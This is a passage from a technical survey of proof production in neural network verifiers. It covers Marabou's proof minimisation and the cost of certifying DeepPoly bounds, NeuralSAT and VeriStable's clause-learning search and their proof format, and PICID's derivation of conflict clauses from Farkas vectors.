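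Keeping the fewest lemmas for each vector does not guarantee the smallest proof overall, so the third algorithm first tries to remove the lemmas with the most dependencies. The lemmas they depend on may then become unnecessary too.

These are the average results of the second algorithm on six benchmarks, compared with the version that keeps every lemma:

| Benchmark | Vectors in the proof | Solving time (s) | Checking time (s) |
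|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 302,021 → 52,890 | 266 → 295 | 66.4 → 7.8 |
| Safety certificates for control systems | 163,592 → 51,284 | 87 → 93 | 13.8 → 2.6 |
| Digit classifier | 49,202 → 8,820 | 1,278 → 1,583 | 1,633 → 266 |
| Wine classifier | 55,343 → 34,853 | 60.9 → 59.7 | 2.7 → 1.9 |
| Robot navigation | 25,550 → 8,017 | 0.55 → 0.58 | 0.32 → 0.11 |
| Text classifiers | 55,067 → 10,119 | 14.7 → 14.9 | 5.9 → 1.0 |

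Dependency analysis accounts for most of the reduction. On the digit classifier, unlike in the 2022 experiments, checking the original proofs took longer than solving the queries. After minimisation, checking was faster than solving.

Minimising proofs also saves memory. With a 16-gigabyte limit, the version that keeps every lemma ran out of memory on 57 of the 180 ACAS Xu queries and proved 82 UNSAT. The version that uses only dependency analysis never ran out of memory. It proved 107 UNSAT and timed out on 29. The second and third algorithms proved 104 and 96, so the algorithm with the smallest proofs did not solve the most queries.

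### The missing symbolic bounds

Marabou 2.0 normally computes DeepPoly bounds at every search state, but its proofs can only record bounds from tableau rows and the ReLU rules. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* notes that the verifier runs more slowly when it produces proofs because it disables unsupported optimisations. In their work on minimisation, Isac and colleagues still list such bounding methods as future work, because the proof would have to justify each linear relaxation.

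In principle, DeepPoly bounds fit the same scheme. For the query s ≥ 3.5, DeepPoly derives s ≤ 3 at the root. The derivation is a weighted sum of constraints:

| Constraint | Weight |
|---|---|
| 3.5 ≤ s | 1 |
| s = p + q | 1 |
| p ≤ 0.5a + 1 | 1 |
| q ≤ 0.5b + 1 | 1 |
| a = x1 + x2 | 0.5 |
| b = x1 − x2 | 0.5 |
| x1 ≤ 1 | 1 |

Adding these up cancels every variable and leaves 3.5 ≤ 3.

The same works for any network. Each step of back-substitution replaces a variable with a linear bound, which means adding a multiple of that bound's inequality. The multiple is never negative, because DeepPoly chooses the upper or lower line according to the sign of the variable's coefficient. Gokavarapu (2025), in *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks*, calls a list of these multiples an entailment certificate and gives a procedure for checking it in exact fractions. *Stress-Testing Neural Network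 Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) classifies CROWN as a method that produces a certificate for a convex relaxation.

Marabou's existing rules can refute s ≥ 3.5 too, because the query's lower bound on s forces both neurons to be active. Without that lower bound, the rules can derive only s ≤ 4 at the root.

### Why certifying them is expensive

The proof must first justify the relaxation. The two lower lines, p ≥ 0 and p ≥ a, are already part of the query as bounds on p and g. The upper line p ≤ 0.5a + 1 is valid only because a lies in [−2, 2], so the proof needs a vector for each limit and a new rule that derives the line from them. In a deeper layer, the limits come from DeepPoly and depend on the relaxations of earlier layers, which the proof must also justify.

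The existing eight rules turn one bound into another and leave the equations unchanged. The new rule would also add a row, because an upper line relates two variables. The line's coefficients change whenever the limits do. For example, when x1 is restricted to [−1, 0], the line becomes p ≤ (a + 2)/3. A verifier that recomputes DeepPoly at each state would have to record new lines each time.

This could make proofs much larger. If all 300 ReLUs of an ACAS Xu network are unstable, a state needs up to 600 vectors just for the limits of the triangles. Without minimisation, the proofs in the 2025 experiments already averaged about 302,000 vectors. Dependency analysis could remove many of the new vectors, and tighter bounds would reduce the number of splits, so it is unclear whether the total would rise or fall.

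Checking a single vector takes fairly little time. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows that the time grows linearly with the number of non-zero coefficients in the constraints and the length of the fractions. Gokavarapu also proves that a contradiction among constraints on d variables can always be proved with at most d + 1 non-zero weights.

Floating-point errors affect the two parts of a proof differently. A small error in a Farkas vector is often harmless. If the second number in w were 0.999 instead of 1, the combined expression for the both-active leaf would be

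1.999·x1 + 0.001·x2 + 0.001·b + g + h − s

The variables no longer cancel exactly, but they all have bounds, so the expression is still at most 1.999 + 0.001 + 0.002 − 2.5 = −0.498. The proof fails only if the error exceeds the margin. Gokavarapu's checker is stricter and rejects any certificate whose variables do not cancel exactly.

A rounded relaxation, by contrast, can be false. If a program rounds the slope in p ≤ (a + 2)/3 down to 0.333, the line limits p to 0.999 at a = 1, where the true output is 1. The relaxation then excludes a value the network can produce, so every bound that uses it may be wrong. Rounding up to 0.334 is safe but loosens the bound slightly. Either the verifier would have to round every relaxation in the safe direction, or the checker would have to recompute them exactly.

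Even an exact proof describes an idealised network that computes with real numbers. The deployed network rounds at every step, and neither Marabou's proofs nor the Imandra checker accounts for this rounding.

### Attempts in 2025 and 2026

*Abstraction-Based Proof Production*, from June 2025, deals with a simpler kind of approximation. It uses CORA, a verification toolbox that shrinks a network by merging neurons with similar ranges. CORA removes these neurons and adds to the next layer an interval covering everything they could have contributed. The proof has two independent parts. One shows that the smaller network's outputs include all those of the original, and the other shows that the smaller network satisfies the requirement.

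In the small network, for example, one could remove the second neuron and replace q with a new input r that ranges over [0, 2]. The first part of the proof shows that q always lies in that range. The second part is an ordinary Marabou proof about s = p + r. This gives s ≤ 4, which refutes s ≥ 4.5 but not s ≥ 3.5. The method certifies interval bounds, so it does not recover the relation between p and q that DeepPoly uses.

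To save time, the procedure first verifies the smaller network without proofs and produces a proof only once the answer is UNSAT. If the smaller network gives a false counterexample, the procedure refines the network and tries again. Even a verifier that cannot produce proofs can do the first step. The paper describes work in progress and has no implementation or measurements, so the expected savings in proof size are untested.

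*TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) is the closest work to certified DeepPoly bounds, though it does not use Marabou. It defines neural networks inside the theorem prover Lean and checks bounds from CROWN and its successors there. A certificate contains each neuron's input range and linear bounds, the slopes of the lower lines, and the phases chosen where the search has split. The checker recalculates the bounds at each neuron and accepts the certificate only if they match.

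George and colleagues tested this on 30 robustness queries for digit classifiers, without case splits. In Lean, interval bounds proved none of them and CROWN bounds proved six, in 14 to 23 seconds depending on the variant. An external program using an optimised version of CROWN proved 13 in about 8 seconds, but those results count as checked only after Lean replays them.

These six proofs also depend on floating-point arithmetic, which Lean used to replay the bounds but cannot reason about in its logic. TorchLean includes a precise model of 32-bit arithmetic that avoids this problem, but it is very slow. In a separate experiment on a neural controller, one stage took 0.015 seconds in PyTorch and about 1,212 seconds in TorchLean with this model.

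## NeuralSAT (2023–2026): GPU bound propagation as the theory solver

NeuralSAT uses DeepPoly-style bound propagation as the theory solver in a DPLL(T) search. Marabou has to switch off its DeepPoly bounds when it produces a proof, whereas NeuralSAT keeps its bounds on and does not justify them. Its proofs list only the cases that the search closed, and a separate checker solves those cases again.

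Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2023), in *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, presented NeuralSAT as a return to the standard SMT architecture. They argue that Planet and Reluplex moved case splits from the Boolean engine into the theory solver, and so lost the benefits of clause learning, theory propagation and restarts. This describes Reluplex better than Planet, which ran MiniSat and learned clauses. The larger change was in the theory solver, where Planet relied on a linear program at each step and NeuralSAT relies mainly on LiRPA, a library that computes CROWN-style bounds and can run on a graphics processor (GPU). The branch-and-bound verifier α,β-CROWN uses the same library.

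### The search loop

NeuralSAT first runs two attack programs, which look for a counterexample by random sampling and by following gradients. If both fail, the search begins. Each hidden neuron gets one Boolean variable, which is true when the neuron is active. The initial clauses state only that each variable is true or false, so they exclude nothing. The search then repeats these steps:

1. *Propagate.* If all literals of a clause but one are false, the last one must be true.
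2. *Deduce.* The theory solver checks whether the phases fixed so far can still lead to a violation. It may also fix more phases.
3. *Decide.* If there is no conflict, NeuralSAT quickly estimates how much a split on each open neuron would tighten the output bounds. It picks the best neuron and gives it a random phase. Each decision starts a new level.
4. *Analyse.* If there is a conflict, NeuralSAT learns a clause and goes back to an earlier level.
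5. *Restart.* If the search takes too long, NeuralSAT discards all decisions but keeps the learned clauses.

The answer is SAT when every neuron has a phase and the linear constraints still have a solution. It is UNSAT when a conflict occurs and no decision is left to undo.

Duong and colleagues illustrate the loop with a network whose inputs are x1 in [−1, 1] and x2 in [−2, 2]. It has two hidden neurons, numbered 3 and 4, with inputs

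z3 = −0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1 and z4 = x1 + x2 − 1

The output is y = ReLU(z4) − ReLU(z3) − 1, and the query is whether y can be above zero. Let v3 and v4 mean that neurons 3 and 4 are active.

| Round | Phases at the start | Theory solver finds | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | y ≤ 1 | still possible, so decide ¬v4 |
| 2 | ¬v4 | y ≤ −1 | conflict, so learn v4 and undo the decision |
| 3 | v4, from the learned clause | y ≤ 0.5 and z3 ≥ 0.5 | still possible, and v3 must be true |
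| 4 | v4 and v3 | no solution | conflict with nothing to undo: UNSAT |

In round 4, both neurons are linear, so y = 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 − 3, which is at most −0.5. The search decided one neuron's phase, and the theory solver supplied the other's.

### How forced phases return to the Boolean side

Round 3 depends on how the theory solver uses the phases it receives. The solver begins with a linear program that contains exact constraints for the neurons whose phase is fixed. The program omits the ReLUs of all other neurons, so it is looser than Planet's, which includes a triangle relaxation for each of them. If the program has no solution, the solver reports a conflict.

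Otherwise, the solver uses the same constraints to narrow the input ranges. In round 3, neuron 4 is active, so x1 + x2 ≥ 1. Since x1 is at most 1, x2 cannot be negative. LiRPA then computes bounds for the whole network from the narrower ranges. The lower bound on z3 is now −0.5·1 + 0.5·0 + 1 = 0.5. Over the original ranges, z3 could fall to −0.5, so neuron 3 was unstable.

LiRPA computes bounds on the hidden neurons in order to bound the output, so NeuralSAT can use them without extra work. It checks the bounds of each neuron that has no phase yet. If the lower bound is above zero, it sets the neuron's variable to true, and if the upper bound is zero or less, it sets the variable to false. The new literals belong to the current decision level, so they are removed when the search undoes that level.

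Looking for every forced literal in this way added 4% to NeuralSAT's running time on average, with a median of 2%. SMT researchers had generally considered such a search inefficient.

### Learning a clause

For conflicts between clauses, NeuralSAT uses the standard method from SAT solvers. It records which clause forced each literal and works backwards from the conflict. Take these four clauses:

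1. ¬v1 ∨ v2
2. ¬v1 ∨ v3 ∨ v5
3. ¬v2 ∨ v4
4. ¬v3 ∨ ¬v4

Suppose the search made v5 false at level 3 and v1 true at level 6. Propagation then makes v2, v4 and v3 true, which violates clause 4. To find the cause, NeuralSAT applies resolution, a rule that merges two clauses with opposite literals of the same variable and drops that variable. Merging clause 4 with clause 2 removes v3 and gives ¬v4 ∨ ¬v1 ∨ v5. Merging the result with clause 3 removes v4, and merging with clause 1 then removes v2, leaving ¬v1 ∨ v5.

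The decisions at levels 4 and 5 did not contribute to this conflict, so the search returns directly to level 3, where v5 is still false and the new clause forces v1 to be false. Plain branch and bound would go back one split at a time.

A conflict from the theory solver is harder to explain because there is no violated clause to start from. In the published pseudocode, the theory solver returns only "true" or "false", so it does not identify a small set of phases that already contradict each other. Nieuwenhuis and colleagues had asked for such a set, and Planet computes one by elastic filtering. Without such a set, the learned clause has to include the negation of every decision on the current branch.

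Zhou and colleagues found that such full clauses prune nothing else in the same search tree. If most of NeuralSAT's clauses are full, they can help only after a restart, when the search splits in a different order.

### The 2023 evaluation

The evaluation used four benchmarks from the 2022 verification competition and a new, harder one. For the new benchmark, the developers generated 42 variants of an image classifier and discarded the problems that α,β-CROWN and MN-BaB, another branch-and-bound verifier, could solve within 20 seconds. This left 60 problems, and the requirement holds in all of them. The time limit was 30 minutes for these problems and 15 minutes for those in the other four benchmarks.

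| Verifier | Requirements proved, of 453 | Counterexamples found, of 136 | Proved on the hard benchmark, of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 452 | 133 | 60 |
| NeuralSAT | 411 | 136 | 58 |
| MN-BaB | 367 | 116 | 47 |
| nnenum | 228 | 78 | – |
| Marabou, 2021 version | 173 | 66 | – |
| Marabou, 2022 version | 126 | 63 | – |

NeuralSAT proved 41 fewer requirements than α,β-CROWN, and small digit classifiers account for 22 of that difference. On those classifiers, the 2021 version of Marabou proved 35 requirements and NeuralSAT proved 34. Marabou has no results on the three larger benchmarks and nnenum has results on only one, which explains much of their low totals.

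Duong and colleagues attribute NeuralSAT's advantage over Marabou on large networks to clause learning. In the largest network, with 62,464 neurons, the learned clauses had 16 literals on average, so each could exclude 2^62,448 combinations of phases. That is one in 65,536 of the total, a share that does not depend on the network's size, and many of the excluded combinations may already be impossible. NeuralSAT also had GPU bounds that Marabou lacked. NeuralSAT solved fewer problems than α,β-CROWN, which has the same bounding library but did not learn clauses.

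One experiment was meant to measure the effect of clause learning and restarts. The full version of NeuralSAT solved 20 more of the 60 hard problems than a version without restarts, an increase of 53%. The full version restarted up to three times, after 300 branches or 50 seconds. The median number of decisions was 9% lower in the full version, even though each restart repeats some work.

Both versions learned clauses, however, so the experiment measures only the effect of restarts. The gain fits the idea that full clauses become useful only in a new tree, but a luckier order of splits could also explain it. Duong and colleagues expect, but did not test, that restarting without the clauses would help little, since it amounts to rerunning the verifier with a different random seed.

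### VeriStable: stabilising neurons and searching in parallel

*Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (Duong, Xu and colleagues, 2024) extends NeuralSAT into a verifier called VeriStable. One addition, neuron stabilisation, spends more time computing bounds to determine neuron phases that LiRPA leaves undecided.

Like Marabou's MILP-based tightening, VeriStable bounds a neuron by solving a mixed-integer program. In the earlier example with x1 in [−1, 0], DeepPoly gives s ≤ 4/3, so a later neuron with input s − 1.2 would look unstable. But the exact maximum of s is 1, so the neuron is inactive and the search never has to split on it.

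Solving such programs for every neuron takes too long, so VeriStable picks the neurons that have a bound closest to zero, where a small improvement may be enough to make the neuron stable. In the experiments it tried 64 neurons at a time. For each neuron it first improves the bound nearer to zero, and it works on the other bound only if the neuron is still unstable. The program includes the phases the search has already fixed, which makes it easier to solve than one for the whole query. If the solver cannot finish, the search continues with the old bounds.

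The other major addition changes the DPLL(T) loop itself. The classical loop follows one branch, and only after a conflict does it go back and try the opposite phase. VeriStable keeps a list of partial phase assignments and works in rounds:

1. Take a batch of assignments from the list, up to 4,000 in the experiments.
2. Run propagation, stabilisation and deduction on all of them in parallel.
3. Drop each assignment that leads to a conflict, and learn a clause from it.
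4. Replace each remaining assignment with two, one for each phase of a chosen neuron.

The answer is UNSAT when the list is empty. The search does not need to backtrack because the opposite phase is already on the list. The assignments in a batch are independent and need about the same amount of work, so the parallel processes do not have to coordinate until the end of the round. VeriStable then gathers the new clauses and uses them in the next round.

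With this change, the search works like branch and bound, except that it also checks a set of clauses at every node. It can no longer jump directly back over irrelevant decisions, which is one benefit of conflict analysis. Full clauses are no more useful here than in the sequential search, so either the clauses must be shorter or the search must restart.

### Which changes helped

Duong and colleagues built another hard benchmark from 38 variants of a digit classifier with 16 properties each. They removed the problems that α,β-CROWN and MN-BaB solved within 200 seconds, which left 90. At least one verifier could solve 51 of these, and the comparison covers only those 51. The time limit was 15 minutes, and the averages include timeouts.

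| Version | Solved, of 51 | Average time (s) |
|---|---|---|
| NeuralSAT | 4 | 867 |
| with stabilisation | 6 | 833 |
| with parallel search | 14 | 713 |
| with parallel search and restarts | 17 | 741 |
| with parallel search and stabilisation | 38 | 431 |
| with all three | 48 | 330 |

Stabilisation helped the sequential search solve only two more problems, but it helped the parallel search solve 24 more. Each stabilised neuron makes the tree narrower, so a batch of a given size covers more of it. Stabilisation worked best early in the search, when a stabilised neuron saves the most splits. Restarts added three solved problems without stabilisation and ten with it.

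The table shows that better bounds helped a great deal. It does not show what clause learning contributed, because all six versions learned clauses. The closest available substitute is the effect of restarts, which was smaller than that of stabilisation in the parallel search.

VeriStable also solved more problems than α,β-CROWN on this benchmark, 48 against 40. The choice of problems favoured VeriStable, because Duong and colleagues had removed those that α,β-CROWN solved quickly but kept those that VeriStable solved quickly. Across four competition benchmarks, the two verifiers each proved 392 requirements.

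### The tool in 2025

NeuralSAT has since adopted VeriStable's stabilisation and parallel search. *NeuralSAT* (Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, 2025) describes a tool that runs much of its theory solver on the GPU and also supports smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid. It chooses its strategy based on the network's structure, splitting the input ranges if the network has few inputs and splitting on neurons otherwise.

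The new version added two optimisations. For small, fully connected ReLU networks, it passes the whole query to a mixed-integer solver before starting the DPLL(T) search, much as Marabou does in its MILP mode. For networks with many outputs, it checks several output constraints at once, which loosens the bounds but uses much less memory.

Duong and colleagues measured the effect on the benchmarks of the 2024 competition, which include 340 networks with up to 68 million parameters. They ran every tool on their own machine with a limit of 500 seconds.

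| Tool | Requirements proved | Counterexamples found | Share of all problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, tuned for each benchmark | 1,298 | 982 | 88.8% |
| NeuralSAT, 2025 version | 1,296 | 981 | 88.7% |
| NeuralSAT, 2024 version | 1,201 | 973 | 84.7% |
| α,β-CROWN, default settings | 892 | 954 | 71.9% |

The 2025 version proved 95 more requirements than its predecessor. Of these, 61 were on two image benchmarks with many outputs, and 33 were on text classifiers, where the gain came from the mixed-integer solver. The looser bounds even led to more proofs, because the older version often ran out of time on networks whose bounds took up too much memory. Neither change involves the Boolean part of the search.

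NeuralSAT used the same settings throughout, while α,β-CROWN's developers had adjusted about ten parameters for each benchmark. With its default settings, α,β-CROWN solved nothing on one benchmark where its tuned version and NeuralSAT both solved 98%. This comparison reflects ease of use more than the two search methods. α,β-CROWN can match NeuralSAT once tuned, but a user with a new network would have to find the right settings.

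The project has also produced CoVeNN, a verifier that breaks a verification problem into smaller parts (Duong, Shriver and colleagues, *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, 2025).

### Proofs that record only the cases

NeuralSAT needed proofs as much as any other verifier. Its developers acknowledge on the project page that bugs made the version in the 2023 competition return wrong answers. They have since fixed these bugs, but NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN each contain about 20,000 lines of code, so either could still have other bugs.

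*Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* (Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, 2025) proposes a proof format that many verifiers can produce. Each time the verifier closes a case, it records the phases that define the case, but not bounds, vectors or any other reason why the case is impossible. The result is an activation pattern tree proof, in which each leaf stands for one closed case.

For the query s ≥ 2.5 on the small network, the search tree had three leaves. With N_1 and N_2 for the inputs of the two ReLUs, the proof looks like this:

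```
(declare-const X_1 Real)
(declare-const X_2 Real)
(declare-const Y_1 Real)
(declare-pwl N_1 ReLU)
(declare-pwl N_2 ReLU)
(assert (>= X_1 -1.0))
(assert (<= X_1 1.0))
(assert (>= X_2 -1.0))
(assert (<= X_2 1.0))
(assert (>= Y_1 2.5))
(assert (or
  (and (< N_1 0))
  (and (>= N_1 0) (< N_2 0))
  (and (>= N_1 0) (>= N_2 0))))
```

The first five lines declare the variables, and the next five state the query. The last assertion lists the leaves: a inactive, a active and b inactive, and both active. The checker reads the weights from the network file, so the proof omits them and stays short.

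The checker first confirms that the leaves form a tree in which every split covers both phases of a neuron. For each leaf, it then adds the leaf's phases to a mixed-integer encoding of the network and the query, and passes the problem to Gurobi. It certifies the proof if Gurobi finds every leaf infeasible and rejects it if any leaf has a solution.

The checker is about 800 lines of Python, 200 of them for optimisations. One optimisation is the stabilisation method from VeriStable. Another tries to skip leaves. When a leaf is infeasible, the checker also tests its parent, and if the parent is infeasible too, the checker can skip the other leaves below it. In the example, the second leaf is infeasible, and so is its parent, the case "a active", because the exact encoding limits s to 2 even with b's phase open. The checker can therefore skip the third leaf. It can also check separate leaves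 in parallel.

### Results on 400 problems

The test set had eight fully connected and eight convolutional networks, with 64 to 3,920 neurons and up to 1.7 million parameters. Each network had 25 robustness properties that hold, for a total of 400 problems. The 1,000-second limit covered verifying the property, writing the proof and checking it.

| Verifier and checker | Fully connected, of 200 | Convolutional, of 200 | Total |
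|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralSAT with the new checker | 186 | 177 | 363 |
| Marabou with its own checker | 69 | 1 | 70 |

These figures compare two complete toolchains, so they don't show how much faster the new checker is. Marabou had to solve each problem before there was anything to check, and it scales poorly to networks of this size.

In slides for a conference talk, Duong and colleagues report a fairer comparison on 54 problems that Marabou had verified, using proofs in the new format extracted from Marabou's own runs. Marabou's checker took 204 seconds on average and 785 at most, while the new checker took 9 on average and 38 at most. The median times were 4 and 3 seconds, so the difference came from the hard proofs. (The slides label 204 and 9 as medians and 4 and 3 as means, but a median of 204 seconds would rule out a mean of 4, so the labels must be swapped.)

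The paper cites Desmartin and colleagues' checker in Imandra as the earlier work. If the comparison used that version, its slow exact arithmetic explains part of the gap.

The format worked with other verifiers too. Duong and colleagues ran two configurations each of NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN, which verified between 337 and 400 of the problems. The checker certified between 93.7% and 99.4% of the resulting proofs. The two tools produced rather different trees:

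| Best configuration of | Leaves per proof, mean (median) | Open neurons per leaf, mean (median) |
|---|---|---|
| NeuralSAT | 95 (36) | 601 (545) |
| α,β-CROWN | 230 (180) | 414 (179) |

NeuralSAT's trees are smaller, but each leaf is harder to check because more neurons still have no fixed phase. For this reason, the checker failed on some proofs with small trees. Stabilisation, which addresses this problem directly, increased the number of certified proofs by 36%. Skipping leaves increased it by 5%, and the two together increased it by 46%.

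### What the checker has to redo and trust

The approach adds almost no work for the verifier, which already tracks the phases it has fixed. The verifier can also use any method to close a leaf, including GPU bounds, learned clauses and cutting planes, because the proof, unlike Marabou's, doesn't have to justify every deduction.

As a result, the checker has to repeat the difficult part. In its correctness argument, the paper describes each leaf as a simple linear program, but a leaf is one only when every neuron in it has a fixed phase. A leaf with hundreds of open neurons is another NP-hard verification problem, and Gurobi has to run its own search to solve it.

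In the extreme case, DeepPoly refutes s ≥ 3.5 at the root, so the proof tree is a single node with no phases, and the checker receives the original query unchanged. In general, the tighter the verifier's bounds, the less its proof contains. The tree helps divide the work, but it doesn't record the reasoning at the leaves. A Farkas vector does, so Marabou's checker doesn't need to repeat any search.

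The 800 lines also exclude Gurobi, which makes up most of the code that a user has to trust. Gurobi is a large commercial program that uses floating-point arithmetic, and the checker accepts its "infeasible" results without further evidence. A rounding error in Marabou's solver usually produces a faulty vector, which Marabou's checker rejects, but a similar error in Gurobi could make the new checker certify a false proof. Gurobi returned false "infeasible" results on vision transformers in the 2023 competition, although the networks here are simpler. NeuralSAT itself uses Gurobi for its linear programs, so one fault could cause errors in both the verifier and the checker.

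The mixed-integer encoding adds the assumption that the checker's own estimates of the neuron bounds are valid. If a bound is too tight, the encoding could exclude a real counterexample.

Duong and colleagues respond that proof checkers normally trust a small set of external tools, and that one could use several solvers to guard against errors in any one of them. This would help against a bug that only one solver has, but less against rounding errors, because most fast solvers use floating-point arithmetic with similar tolerances. Running every leaf through two or three solvers would also multiply the checking time, and the experiments used only Gurobi. A solver with exact arithmetic would be a stronger safeguard, but probably much slower.

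The abstract describes the checking algorithm as proven correct, based on a short argument that assumes a correct solver. To test the program, Duong and colleagues used CrossHair, a tool that explores the possible paths through Python code, on a simplified version of about 100 lines that left out the optimisations and replaced Gurobi with a simple stand-in. CrossHair confirmed the expected result on 58 paths before running out of time, and its overall status was "unknown". This gives some assurance that the checker certifies a proof only if every leaf passes, but none that the check at each leaf is correct.

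The format also covers less than the verifier does. The checker supports fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks. The developers excluded residual networks from the tests because the checker did not yet support them. They also left out ACAS Xu, where the verifiers did not need to split on neurons. A tree of phases cannot record splits on input ranges, or splits on neurons with smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid, which have no phases.

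Duong and colleagues suggest that verifiers could produce proofs that are easier to check. NeuralSAT could keep splitting after its bounds have already closed a case, giving the checker more but simpler leaves to solve in parallel. Developers could use the fast settings while working on a network and the slower ones for the final proof. If the splitting continued until every neuron's phase was fixed, each leaf would be an ordinary linear program, and the checker could verify a Farkas vector instead of trusting Gurobi. With hundreds of open neurons per leaf, however, the tree could be far too large to build.

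## PICID (2025–2026): a full SMT architecture with standard proofs

PICID combines CaDiCaL, a leading SAT solver, with the proof-producing version of Marabou. Unlike NeuralSAT, it does without GPU bounds and DeepPoly, but it records its search in enough detail that a checker never has to solve a leaf again. *Proof-Driven Clause Learning in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli et al., 2025) sets out the main idea. When Marabou proves that a combination of phases is impossible, the proof also shows which phases were responsible, and their negations form the conflict clause.

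Isac and colleagues had already suggested this use of Farkas vectors in 2022. Other verifiers get their clauses less directly. Planet solves extra linear programs to shorten each clause, and NeuralSAT's published algorithm has no method for explaining a theory conflict. *DeepCDCL* (2024) describes a verifier in which some threads search while others analyse the impossible combinations already found and add the resulting clauses to a shared pool.

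### The case for separating phases from arithmetic

In PICID, CaDiCaL handles the phases and the learned clauses, and Marabou handles the linear constraints. Isac and colleagues give four reasons for this separation:

- The design is cleaner, because each part does one kind of reasoning.
- Developers can plug in a modern SAT solver, so the verifier benefits from progress in SAT solving.
- Solving is often faster.
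- Other theory solvers could join later.

Nobody has tested the last point yet. The point about speed depends on the theory solver. cvc5, a general SMT solver with the same architecture, solved none of the ACAS Xu queries within two hours.

The separation also helps with proofs. CaDiCaL can already record its reasoning in a standard format, so Marabou only has to prove the arithmetic.

### How CaDiCaL and Marabou exchange phases and clauses

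Most SMT solvers connect their SAT solver to the rest of the program with custom code, which makes the SAT solver hard to replace. *Satisfiability Modulo User Propagators* (Fazekas, Niemetz and colleagues, 2024) proposes a general interface called IPASIR-UP. Adding it to CaDiCaL took about 800 lines of C++, and cvc5 can use CaDiCaL through it. Isac and colleagues know of no other neural network verifier that implements it.

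CaDiCaL controls the search and calls Marabou at fixed points. Some calls only pass on information, and others require an answer:

| Call from CaDiCaL | What Marabou does |
|---|---|
| These phases are now fixed | sets the matching bounds, which may tighten others |
| A new decision level has started | saves its current state |
| The search has gone back to level k | restores the state it had at level k |
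| Is any phase forced? | runs its solver if necessary and returns one forced phase at a time |
| Why was this phase forced? | returns a clause that explains it |
| Is there a clause to add? | returns a conflict clause if it has found a contradiction |
| Which phase should come next? | returns the phase with the highest score |
| Every phase is fixed: is there a solution? | solves the remaining linear program |

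Fazekas and colleagues describe the order of these calls in a simplified loop. CaDiCaL first draws all the conclusions it can from its clauses, which takes little time. It then calls the theory solver for forced phases, and after that for new clauses. If some phases are still open, it makes a decision; otherwise, it calls the theory solver for the final check.

CaDiCaL receives forced phases one at a time so that it can test each one immediately. If its clauses already imply the opposite phase, there is a conflict, and the remaining forced phases no longer matter.

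CaDiCaL requests an explanation for a phase forced by Marabou only if that phase later contributes to a conflict. Many forced phases never do, so Marabou can skip the analysis that would produce their explanations.

Marabou also influences the SAT solver's decisions, using a score that combines Marabou's usual splitting rule with VSIDS, a SAT heuristic that favours variables involved in recent conflicts. Fazekas and colleagues warn that overriding a SAT solver's own decisions carries a high risk of ruining its performance. But a SAT solver has no access to the network's weights, so the risk is easier to justify in a network verifier than in most programs.

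### Reading a conflict clause off a Farkas vector

The example in the paper is a network with three inputs, two ReLUs and one output. Let c1 and c2 be the inputs of the two ReLUs, d1 and d2 their outputs, and g1 and g2 the gaps between output and input. The equations are:

1. x1 − x2 − c1 = 0
2. 2·x2 + x3 − c2 = 0
3. d2 − d1 − y = 0
4. d1 − c1 − g1 = 0
5. d2 − c2 − g2 = 0

The inputs are never negative, x1 is at most 1, and the query is whether y can be −2 or less. (Bound tightening could refute such a small query without a split, but a split shows how the method works.)

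Let v1 mean that neuron 1 is active. Suppose the first decision is v1, so Marabou sets the upper bound of g1 to zero. Simplex then finds a contradiction and returns the vector w = (1, −1, −1, −1, 1). Multiplying the equations by these numbers and adding them up gives

x1 − 3·x2 − x3 + g1 − g2 + y = 0

The largest possible value of the left side depends on six bounds:

| Term | Bound used | Largest value | Where the bound comes from |
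|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | x1 ≤ 1 | 1 | the query |
| −3·x2 | x2 ≥ 0 | 0 | the query |
| −x3 | x3 ≥ 0 | 0 | the query |
| g1 | g1 ≤ 0 | 0 | the decision v1 |
| −g2 | g2 ≥ 0 | 0 | true of every ReLU |
| y | y ≤ −2 | −2 | the query |

The total is −1, so the equation cannot hold. Only one of the six bounds depends on a phase, so the conflict clause is ¬v1.

CaDiCaL adds the clause, goes back to the start of the search and makes neuron 1 inactive. Now d1 is zero, and the vector (0, 0, −1, 0, 0) gives d1 − d2 + y, which is at most −2. This again involves only the phase of neuron 1, so the second clause is v1. The two clauses contradict each other, so the answer is UNSAT.

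If the search had made neuron 2 active before it branched on neuron 1, a clause that negates every decision would be ¬v1 ∨ ¬v2, where v2 means that neuron 2 is active. PICID would still learn ¬v1, a shorter clause that prunes more of the tree, because the vector uses no bound that depends on neuron 2's phase.

In larger networks, many of the bounds come from lemmas, the recorded steps that carry a bound across a ReLU. The algorithm therefore works recursively:

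1. Combine the equations using the vector, and find which upper and lower bounds the contradiction needs.
2. Ignore the bounds that come from the query.
3. If a bound comes from a phase that the search has fixed, add the negation of that phase to the clause.
4. If a bound comes from a lemma, put the lemma on a list.
5. Remove lemmas from the list that the contradiction does not need, using proof minimisation.
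6. Treat the vector of each remaining lemma in the same way, and add the phases found there to the clause.

When analysing a lemma, the algorithm considers only bounds older than the lemma, so the analysis cannot become circular. It also stores each lemma's clause in case another part of the proof uses the same lemma.

The network with two inputs from the earlier sections shows how the recursion works. For the query s ≥ 1.25 with x2 ≥ −0.5, the solver first made neuron a inactive. That forced b to be active, and a contradiction followed. In terms of the variables used for Marabou's proofs, the contradiction is

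p + h + a − 2·x2 − s = 0

where the left side is at most 0 + 0 + 0 + 1 − 1.25 = −0.25. The limits p ≤ 0 and a ≤ 0 both follow from the decision to make a inactive. The limit h ≤ 0 comes from a lemma, which in turn depends on s ≥ 1.25 and p ≤ 0. Every path leads back either to the query or to the same decision, so the clause is simply A, meaning that a must be active. In the earlier run, the solver needed to combine two clauses to reach this result.

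The algorithm solves no new linear programs, but it does not always produce the shortest possible clause, because a contradiction can have several valid vectors and the algorithm analyses only the one that simplex returns.

The same algorithm explains forced phases. When CaDiCaL requests a reason, PICID applies it to the lemma that fixed the phase.

### One proof for both solvers

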